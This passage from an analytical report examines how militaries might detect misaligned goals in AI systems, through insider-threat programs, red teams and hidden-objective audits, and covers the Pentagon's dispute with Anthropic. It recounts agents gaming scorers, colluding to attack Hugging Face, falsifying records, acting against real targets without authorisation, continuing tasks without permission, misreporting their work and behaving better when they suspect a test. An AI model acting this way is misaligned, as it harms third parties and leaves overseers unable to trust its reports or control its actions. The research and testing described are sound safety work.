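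Pistillo and colleagues compare harmful actions by models in experiments to familiar offences. A model that secretly reports its employer to outsiders would be leaking if it disclosed classified material, and a model that copies its own parameters elsewhere might be stealing government property. They add that models have lied to overseers and secretly tried to gain access to restricted tools, which would help an insider do more damage and escape notice.

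They ask for three things at a minimum:

- Testers should try to provoke a model into misusing its access, in the circumstances in which it will work.
- Monitors should watch the model continuously, report misaligned actions and block them.
- Agencies should add further controls, so that a model that gets past the tests and the monitors still can't do harm.

They also want rules on which behaviours would disqualify a model from access, and procedures for containing a model and withdrawing its authority. Of these measures, only the tests are meant to find a misaligned goal before it does damage. The others detect misbehaviour as it happens or limit the damage afterwards.

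#### Why current programs cover only people

Congress defined an insider threat in the US defence authorisation act for 2017 as one "presented by a person" who has or once had access, according to *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*, from the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, DCSA. Military organisations report a case to the agency's center when an individual's behaviour meets certain criteria.

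The Department of Defense's current rules, *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), likewise apply to "any person" with access. They direct personnel officials to share payroll records, disciplinary files, requests to do outside work, and records of suspension and leave. These records make sense for spotting an employee with debts or a grievance, but they don't exist for a model.

The program's data collection would be easier to extend to AI agents, because the same rules provide for collecting the data that any user of any Pentagon network generates, and agents generate plenty. But organisations may have little monitoring to build on. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI* cites a DCSA bulletin in which 44 percent of the organisations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing.

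Civilian guidance has the same limit. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026, adding material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide omits the risk from AI systems themselves, and quotes a security chief at the software company SailPoint who would count AI agents as insiders.

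Counterintelligence in the strict sense is narrower still. The Pentagon definition quoted by FAS describes a counterintelligence insider as someone who uses authorised access on behalf of a foreign intelligence entity. A model would come close to this description if an enemy had planted a secret loyalty in it, but not if its training had simply gone wrong.

Senator Jim Banks applied the enemy-centred view to AI in October 2026, in a letter urging the Pentagon to guard against insiders at AI companies. He meant employees who might steal a model's parameters or plant a backdoor in it, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

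Even so, the word "insider" is spreading to AI agents. At an industry event that December, a technology chief at the security company Illumio said agencies might be deploying "the most dangerous insider threat" they would ever face. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies' 'Most Dangerous Insider Threat,' Experts Warn*, he and his fellow speakers mostly describe the dangers of excessive access and of enemies manipulating agents by prompt injection. The article doesn't cover goals that an agent learned by itself. The speakers sell products or services against the dangers they describe, so they have an interest in comparing agents to insider threats.

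#### How far the analogy holds

The insider analogy's main strength is that it doesn't require an outside attacker. The 2017 act already covers a person who does harm "wittingly, or unwittingly". If Congress added AI systems to the definition, a misaligned goal that nobody planted could fall under an existing security program, which would partly repair the fourth premise.

But Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The prospect of prison may deter an employee who thinks of selling secrets, but it isn't clear what would deter a model. An agency that suspends an analyst loses only one worker, but suspending a model that a million people use could stop much of its work, so officials would be under heavy pressure to explain away warning signs about the model.

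In other respects, models are easier to vet than people. Testers can put a model through a thousand simulated temptations, which nobody can do with a job applicant before granting a clearance, though the model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in controlled, adversarial experiments doesn't necessarily mean that models will misbehave in service. They think the possibility is still worth preparing for, which is reasonable given the access involved. Their memo and the CNAS paper aren't entirely independent, since CNAS thanks Pistillo for feedback on its draft.

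A security officer might accept all this and still see no need to find out what a model's goals are. The Illumio executive advised blocking an agent's connections by default, allowing only specific ones, and not relying on the instructions it has received. This protects against a model that has a bad goal, that an enemy has tricked, or that makes mistakes. It is also probably cheaper than investigating goals, so an agency that adopted the insider analogy might buy restrictions and monitoring and skip testing for misaligned goals.

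Restrictions help less as armed forces give their models more tasks. CNAS expects growing pressure to relax them, because planning models are more useful when connected to command systems, and cyber models are more useful with internet access. A force that wanted those benefits would need some other reason to trust the model, and the goals the model had learned would then matter.

The insider route would also do little to find misaligned goals in weapons, because it suits language models that handle documents, email and networks. The generator-hunting drone has access to almost none of these, and a security office would have no reason to investigate it. Someone would still have to move a generator during a test to check what the drone is pursuing.

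## Whether red-team methods can find a misaligned goal

If testers suspect that a drone built to hunt launchers is actually steering toward the generator, they can check in an afternoon by using a longer cable to move the generator away from the launcher. The fault is much harder to find if nobody suspects the generator. Red teams look for faults that nobody has thought of, and since 2025 researchers have used similar methods to look for hidden goals in language models, with mixed success.

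### Searching for a bad answer and searching for a different aim

A robustness red team begins with an input whose right answer it knows, such as a photograph of a bomber, and looks for the allowed change that does the most damage. A team hunting for a misaligned goal has to find a situation in which the system competently does something its operators don't want. The notation from the CoinRun experiments can express this:

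$$\max_{s\in E'}\;\left[R(\pi^{R},s)-R(\pi,s)\right]$$

As before, π is the system's behaviour, R the intended reward, π^R the behaviour that would earn the most of it, and E′ the set of new situations. R(π, s) is the intended reward the system earns in a situation s from that set. The bracket is how much less intended reward the system earns than π^R would. In CoinRun this difference was close to zero when the coin was at the right-hand end, and large when the coin was somewhere the player ran past.

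This formula, like the robustness formula, concerns the worst case instead of the average, so some red-team habits carry over. Testers assume that a failure exists and keep varying their tests until they find it. Software that writes thousands of hostile prompts can also write thousands of unusual situations.

But a program can work through the allowed changes to a photograph only because someone has listed them. Nobody can list E′, so someone still has to think of the right situation to test, as with the road-driving robot.

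Testers also need to know the right answer in each new situation. This is simple for the drone, which should hit the launcher wherever the generator stands. For the supply planner that overvalues stockpiles, an expert would have to work out the best order for each invented week before anyone could tell how far the planner fell short, and experts might disagree.

Even a large shortfall in reward doesn't prove that a goal is misaligned, because a system that can't act competently also earns little. The team therefore has to check whether a single aim explains the system's behavior in several other situations, as Langosco and colleagues did when they made the wall at the end of CoinRun permeable.

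### How many tests it takes

Suppose a situation that reveals the wrong goal turns up once in every 10,000 situations, and testers draw situations at random. If p is the rate and n the number of tests, the chance P of meeting at least one revealing situation is:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Random tests | Chance of at least one revealing situation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |
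| 46,000 | 99.0% |

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the revealing behaviour at least once, testers need about three divided by the rate at which it occurs. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 tests. A chatbot can answer that many questions overnight, but an army that flew one test drone a day would need 82 years. The army could use a simulator, but only one that includes the conditions that reveal the goal, and a simulator that places every generator 5 metres from its launcher leaves them out. Testers also have to recognise the behaviour when they see it. If they dismiss half the revealing cases as ordinary misses, they need about 60,000 tests.

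Varying one feature at a time takes fewer tests. A team that listed 200 features of a launcher site and ran ten tests with each one changed would need 2,000 tests, and would find the generator fault if cable length was on the list. Faults that appear only when two features change together take many more tests to find, because 200 features make 19,900 pairs.

The odds in the table don't apply to an enemy, who can choose situations instead of meeting them at random. Once enemy crews know that long cables save launchers, a situation that was rare in peacetime occurs every time. Thousands of crews improvising every day also amount to a large test programme. An army's red team can search deliberately too, and it has the system to experiment on, but it has to find every fault that matters, while the enemy needs to find only one.

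Anthropic did something like a search for rare events after its models broke into outside organisations. A first scan of its records picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. If each incident was in one transcript, a random sample of 30,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 1.3 percent chance of including any of them. All four came from cybersecurity exercises that one partner had built, so a tester who concentrated on those exercises would have been far more likely to find them.

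### The hidden-objective audit of 2025

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether investigators could discover a goal concealed in a model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues gave a language model documents describing flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws.

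The model went on to exploit flaws it had encountered only in written descriptions, a concealed form of specification gaming. It had therefore learned something closer to a general aim of getting high marks from the scoring program than to a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, studied the model's internal features and tried to get it to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only question the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

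One failure is weak evidence, but the result fits what the teams had to work with. The training documents described the flaws explicitly, so a team that searched them was likely to find the answer. CoinRun's training levels contained no text describing the goal of going right. Access to training data would therefore help less with a goal that arose from rewards alone, and a defence ministry often can't get that data.

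### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could run the same kind of audit hundreds of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public parameters, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked.

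The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model with each set of tools, which makes 896 runs per set:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
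| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Samples of what the model would write as the user | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words someone else had written | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a varied set of prompts written by a helper model. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Much of the benefit seems to have come from trying many different situations, as expected if the hard part of the search is covering E′.

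Tools that examined the models' internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 audit, because the AI investigator never had the training data and often used good tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it didn't use some tools, couldn't always separate evidence from noise, and sometimes failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. Skilled people might get more out of the same tools.

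The success rates depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator was right in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared when the researchers also used the stronger of their two methods of training models not to confess. Goals that arise in ordinary training come from rewarded behaviour, not written descriptions, so the models that were harder to investigate are probably the better guide.

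No single method found every behaviour. The investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs using ordinary chat, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Using Petri's transcripts, it found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Deference tends to appear over a long conversation, which Petri simulates, rather than in response to a single question.

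The investigator also had an advantage that defence testers lack, because it knew that somebody had hidden something in every model it examined.

### Models that recognise a test

A vision network that mistakes a bomber for a building does so whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may be able to distinguish a test from real use. If it behaves better when it detects a test, red-teamers will underestimate how badly it behaves in real use.

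In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, because scheming is hard to observe. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a written set of principles against covert action and reason about it before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training and comprised more than 180 simulated environments, the share of cases with covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

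That is a reduction of about thirtyfold, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some of it came from models recognizing the tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, a model acted covertly less often if it thought it was being tested and more often if it didn't.

They also applied the training to a model in which they had planted a hidden goal. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but further red-teaming still brought out misbehaviour. An army could take some encouragement from this, since persistent red-teaming found misbehaviour that the training had not removed.

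Anthropic met the same difficulty when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, the model said that it might be in a test. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal features that seemed to represent this suspicion, and in some cases the model behaved worse. Its good audit results therefore partly reflected how it behaves when it suspects a test. Suppressing the suspicion is a useful check, but it requires access to the model's internals and a reliable way to identify the right features.

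Testers can try to make tests more realistic, but small clues are hard to remove. In April 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported testing an open-source agent in a closed-off environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

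Evaluation awareness also increases the number of tests needed to find a misaligned goal. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, misaligned behaviour that would otherwise appear once in 10,000 tests appears once in 100,000, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300,000 tests. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the goal. Researchers planted an example of this in the sleeper-agent models, which wrote secure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2023.

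Operational tests with ordinary troops may be harder for a military AI system to recognise as tests than laboratory exercises. But a planning model could still detect that a unit reports no casualties, or that all its messages come from one training area.

### Security tests that exposed something else

Some of the clearest evidence about how models behave has come from tests designed to measure something else. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. A few days later, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

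Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had not built the research model to display dangerous tendencies.

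Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as set. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of its target programs have this problem. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and assumed that an automated scorer would read their records to check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI used no such scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to copy answers. When the news broke, The Decoder reported that the agents were after solutions to the benchmark.

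The investigators also found that about 7 percent of the agents whose records they studied had falsified small parts of them, apparently as experiments. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not the staff.

OpenAI wasn't looking for this conduct. It later said in a conference presentation that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Its security staff began to investigate in early July, after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. The conduct was common for weeks before anyone recognised it, and more tests would hardly have helped if nobody was reading the results for signs of cooperation.

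UK AISI had a similar surprise in its own cyber tests that summer. It reported that in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, conducted with several models, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. At a rate of 10 in 122, about 35 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed such cases on the same day.

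UK AISI then tested for the behaviour on purpose. In September 2026 it published simulations in which OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, could carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. UK AISI reported that Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

By contrast, OpenAI's own simulations produced 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about Sol across 54,218 tasks, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in the subject, but it concludes cautiously that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tried and that this doesn't establish that Astra will respect its limits everywhere.

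The two bodies counted different things, so both results may be right. Together, the results suggest that a tester's choice of situations can determine which model looks safer, regardless of the number of tests.

OpenAI also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules) significantly better than Sol. A model can therefore become more robust to hostile inputs yet attack targets nobody assigned to it more often in at least one kind of situation.

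On 28 September, the day UK AISI published its simulations, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The reasons came from OpenAI's own safety and alignment tests, which did not involve an adversary. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* lists problems that include continuing tasks without permission, using outside tools unsafely, and giving inaccurate accounts of what the model had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. Tests of a model's conduct can therefore change a company's decision, as they did here for conduct that appeared often enough to measure, but nobody has claimed that they would catch a goal the model was hiding.

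### Misaligned goals or too much zeal

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by one of the investigators, published an essay on the attack with a comment suggesting that the models in most of these cases were simply trying too hard to finish the job. Such an agent may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator without having any further aim. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own incidents, finding recklessness but no goal beyond the assigned task.

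OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra fits too. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within permitted limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work was complete. Training that rewards a model for overcoming obstacles may well teach it to treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

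Zeal explains the UK AISI incident fairly well. According to OpenAI, UK AISI had named the networks the agents could attack and had given the agents internet access to download tools, but hadn't told them explicitly what they could do with that access. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm, though a careful human tester would have left strangers' computers alone without them.

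The Hugging Face case is harder to explain this way, because the instructions were clear. Each agent was told to use one particular flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. An impossible task then separated two aims that usually go together, as the moved coin did in CoinRun. An agent that aimed to solve the problem as set would have tried, failed and reported that it couldn't be done. Many of the agents instead spent days trying to get a passing score. This looks like specification gaming learned in training, and an aim of scoring well differs from what OpenAI intended.

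Some agents also risked their own results so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own assignment would not do that, although several of these agents had already concluded that their own chances were poor. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents joined in knowing that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher pointed out that the models had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases. If the inclination came from that training, a habit that OpenAI wanted in one setting caused harm in another, much as the chest-opening player kept collecting keys when keys were plentiful.

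"Misaligned goal" seems a fair description of what drove the Hugging Face attack, as long as it means a learned preference for passing scores and for cooperation. Nothing in the evidence points to a lasting aim of harming people or escaping control. The cause matters in practice. If an army's planning agent is merely too zealous, its operators can state the limits more clearly, but if it has learned to seek good scores, it may just work around them.

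Establishing even this much took unusual access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of credits for AI analysis. They had about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, though most lacked small parts of what the agent had done. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They warn that they can't be sure its analysis was honest.

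The scope that the Hugging Face investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and before this investigation, METR had urged companies to examine the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them, preferably with independent researchers. A defence ministry that bought such a model and saw it misbehave would need the same cooperation from its supplier, including access to the training records, which the Hugging Face investigators didn't examine.

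## What the Pentagon means by alignment

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, over trust and who decides how the armed forces use a model. Officials wrote of "imperfect alignment" and "hidden biases", but they mostly weren't referring to misaligned goals.

"Alignment" has at least three meanings in defence use. Suppose a planning model sends a supply convoy through a crowded town. An officer might call the model misaligned because a decent planner would have avoided the civilians. Here, alignment means matching human preferences or values. A procurement official might reserve "misaligned" for a model that refused to plan the convoy because its developer had forbidden such work. Alignment then means obeying the buyer rather than the vendor. An AI researcher might suspect that the model had learned in training to save fuel and would pick the shortest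 road whatever its users wanted. In that sense, an aligned model has no learned aim that departs from what its developers and operators intend.

A model can have any one of these faults without the others. It may plan every convoy without objection and still choose routes to minimize the fuel bill. A model that refuses to plan one may be doing exactly what its developer wanted.

### Alignment in the Pentagon's lexicon

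The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office publishes a lexicon of AI terms that defines alignment as a measure of whether generative AI models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". The lexicon cites a list of keywords for BIG-bench, a collection of test problems for language models, as its source. The definition does not specify whose preferences count, although a general, a software company and the public may well want different things.

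The office also defines an "alignment problem", in which a system's responses don't match people's moral or aesthetic preferences. It adds that the system may be optimising for tractable answers to complicated social problems, which comes close to specification gaming. But both definitions cover only generative AI, which produces text or images, so they wouldn't apply to a drone that had learned to steer by generators.

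Both entries are labelled "AI Ethics and Governance", while adversarial examples, data poisoning and AI red teaming come under "Security". The lexicon isn't binding, but the labels suggest that the office sees alignment as a job for people other than the red team. Its definition of red teaming is still broad enough to include testing for misaligned goals, because it covers exercises for finding "vulnerabilities or bugs", and a wrong goal learned in training would be a bug.

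### "Imperfect alignment" in the January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy that told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026, a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025). He didn't say what he meant by alignment. The sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins", between an order to treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive and an order to measure how quickly the main AI projects deploy their systems.

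Hegseth can hardly have used "alignment" to mean obedience to the buyer. Later in the same memorandum, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract within 180 days and to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that gets in the way of truthful answers. He would not have given those orders if he were willing to accept imperfect obedience.

Hegseth was most likely speaking loosely and meant that new systems won't do quite what their users want at first, but that it is better to issue them anyway and then fix them. He wanted operators to have AI tools, give feedback within days, and get updates faster than the enemy could adapt. This approach would tolerate a wrong aim learned in training as one of many imperfections. His sentence is weak evidence that the Pentagon knowingly decided to live with misaligned goals, because nothing around it shows that he was thinking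 of them.

His other orders matter more to the search for such goals. He told the digital and AI office to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Thirty days is enough to question a chatbot at length but very little for an audit that needs the supplier's training data, especially since the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic as a company.

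Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact" to help decide which systems keep their funding. But a system can have a large impact on missions before anyone notices what goal it is pursuing. The generator-hunting drone, for example, would have scored well until an enemy crew used a longer cable to move its generator farther away.

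### The dispute with Anthropic

#### The two usage limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

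In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

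The Pentagon said it didn't want those uses anyway. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. So the practical disagreement was mainly about who would make the final decision.

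Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He didn't say the models were unsafe, but he said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

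#### The designation

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of sensitive systems, and officials normally reserve it for firms tied to foreign adversaries. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and made it formal on 3 March under two statutes.

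Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum he had signed the day before. He wrote that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto", that the company had become hostile in the press, and that it might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also warned that the Pentagon would be running a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

Later in March, Michael said that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because Anthropic's policy preferences were built into the model. Anthropic publishes the values it tries to give Claude in a document it calls a constitution. Michael objected to the use of Anthropic's principles, but the Pentagon's own lexicon has a neutral entry for the method itself, "constitutional artificial intelligence", which uses a set of principles to train a model.

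#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each statute. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute before her concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She noted that the government had kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

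The government's case in the other court rested on trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the May hearing the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that didn't trust a model could simply stop buying it.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the government said that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives, and they held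 that this statute, unlike the one in the California case, doesn't require malicious intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Lin had read the same incidents differently. The agency that encountered refusals was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, and Amodei had then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

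On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company and warned that the designation could discourage developers from adding safeguards at all (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the surviving designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

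The Pentagon has a serious argument, which Thayer (2026) makes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that operational uncertainty arises when a supplier of vital AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander whose software refuses a lawful order in battle has a problem, however good the supplier's motives. Anthropic's best answer is that its two limits were contractual promises, which couldn't cause such a refusal, and that it had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. But Anthropic's training can cause refusals, as it did in the commercial model, so a buyer may reasonably ask what values a supplier has trained into its model.

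### Written values and unwritten aims

Officials came closest to worrying about undisclosed goals when Michael referred to "hidden biases or backdoors". Even then, he had in mind goals that someone had put there, because he described the black box as under the control of "a hostile party". His other complaints were about things Anthropic had said openly, and he was still making such complaints in November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that the company's terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

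A buyer can read a published set of values and reject it, but an aim that a model picked up in training appears in no document and may even contradict the published values. Anthropic's constitution is evidence of what the company intended Claude to value, but only testing Claude would show how well the training worked. The record in the California case contains no sign that fear of hidden biases led to any such test, though officials may have run secret tests that had no part in the decision. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, it and its cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record doesn't discuss why these tests would have missed hidden biases.

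The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If so, changing suppliers would do nothing about misaligned goals, since any large model might have them. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. Lin listed as undisputed facts that language models can depart from their trainers' goals and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision, but nobody in the case based an argument on these facts.

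The appeals court may have unintentionally made such an argument easier. If a supplier's intent doesn't matter, the Pentagon could exclude a model for a dangerous aim that nobody gave it. Most defence definitions of an AI threat don't allow this, because they assume an enemy. But the ruling only permits exclusion. It doesn't require anyone to look for such aims, and the judges relied on refusals, which anyone can see. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this statute too. If the full court adopted her view, the Pentagon would lose this option.

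### Low refusal rates

The Pentagon has reportedly also asked for models with low refusal rates. This measure is easy to calculate and suits a buyer who wants obedience. If one model refuses 30 of 1,000 lawful requests and another refuses 2, the second is more convenient for a staff officer.

The model that refuses least may be the one with the misaligned goal. A medical chatbot that had learned to agree with its users would hardly ever refuse, and a supply planner that overvalued stockpiles would fill in every order anyone asked for. Refusals show up in the first week of use, while faults like these may take months to notice, so a buyer who ranks models by refusals could easily pick the worse one.

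A model pushed to refuse less might also learn to exceed limits that its users want it to respect, a problem like the one OpenAI reported with GPT-6.1 Astra. An army could reduce the danger by counting refusals of lawful requests separately from compliance with requests that exceeded the user's authority.

### In the Moment

DARPA has tried to measure alignment in the sense of matching people's preferences. Its In the Moment program, announced in 2022, deals with decisions on which experts disagree, such as which of several casualties a medic should treat first. Because these decisions have no agreed right answer, researchers compare an algorithm's choices with those of people the armed forces already trust.

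Researchers first look for the attributes that shape a trusted person's choices, such as how much weight a medic gives to a casualty's chance of survival. They estimate these attributes from the medic's decisions in a set of scenarios, give an algorithm similar scenarios, and calculate how closely the two profiles match. The evaluation plan was then to show triage professionals decisions made by people, by algorithms tuned to match them, and by untuned algorithms, without saying which were which. The professionals would choose which decision-maker they would hand the task to, to test whether they put more trust in a closer match.

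*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a published study for the program by a team that includes Kitware researchers, uses 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. Among these are fairness and moral desert, the idea that some people deserve help more than others. The researchers could shift the choices of openly available language models towards an attribute by describing it in the prompt, without retraining the models. This is useful if commanders want a model to follow a particular medic's priorities. It shows how a model responds to an instruction, but is little evidence of what the model would pursue in situations its instructions don't cover.

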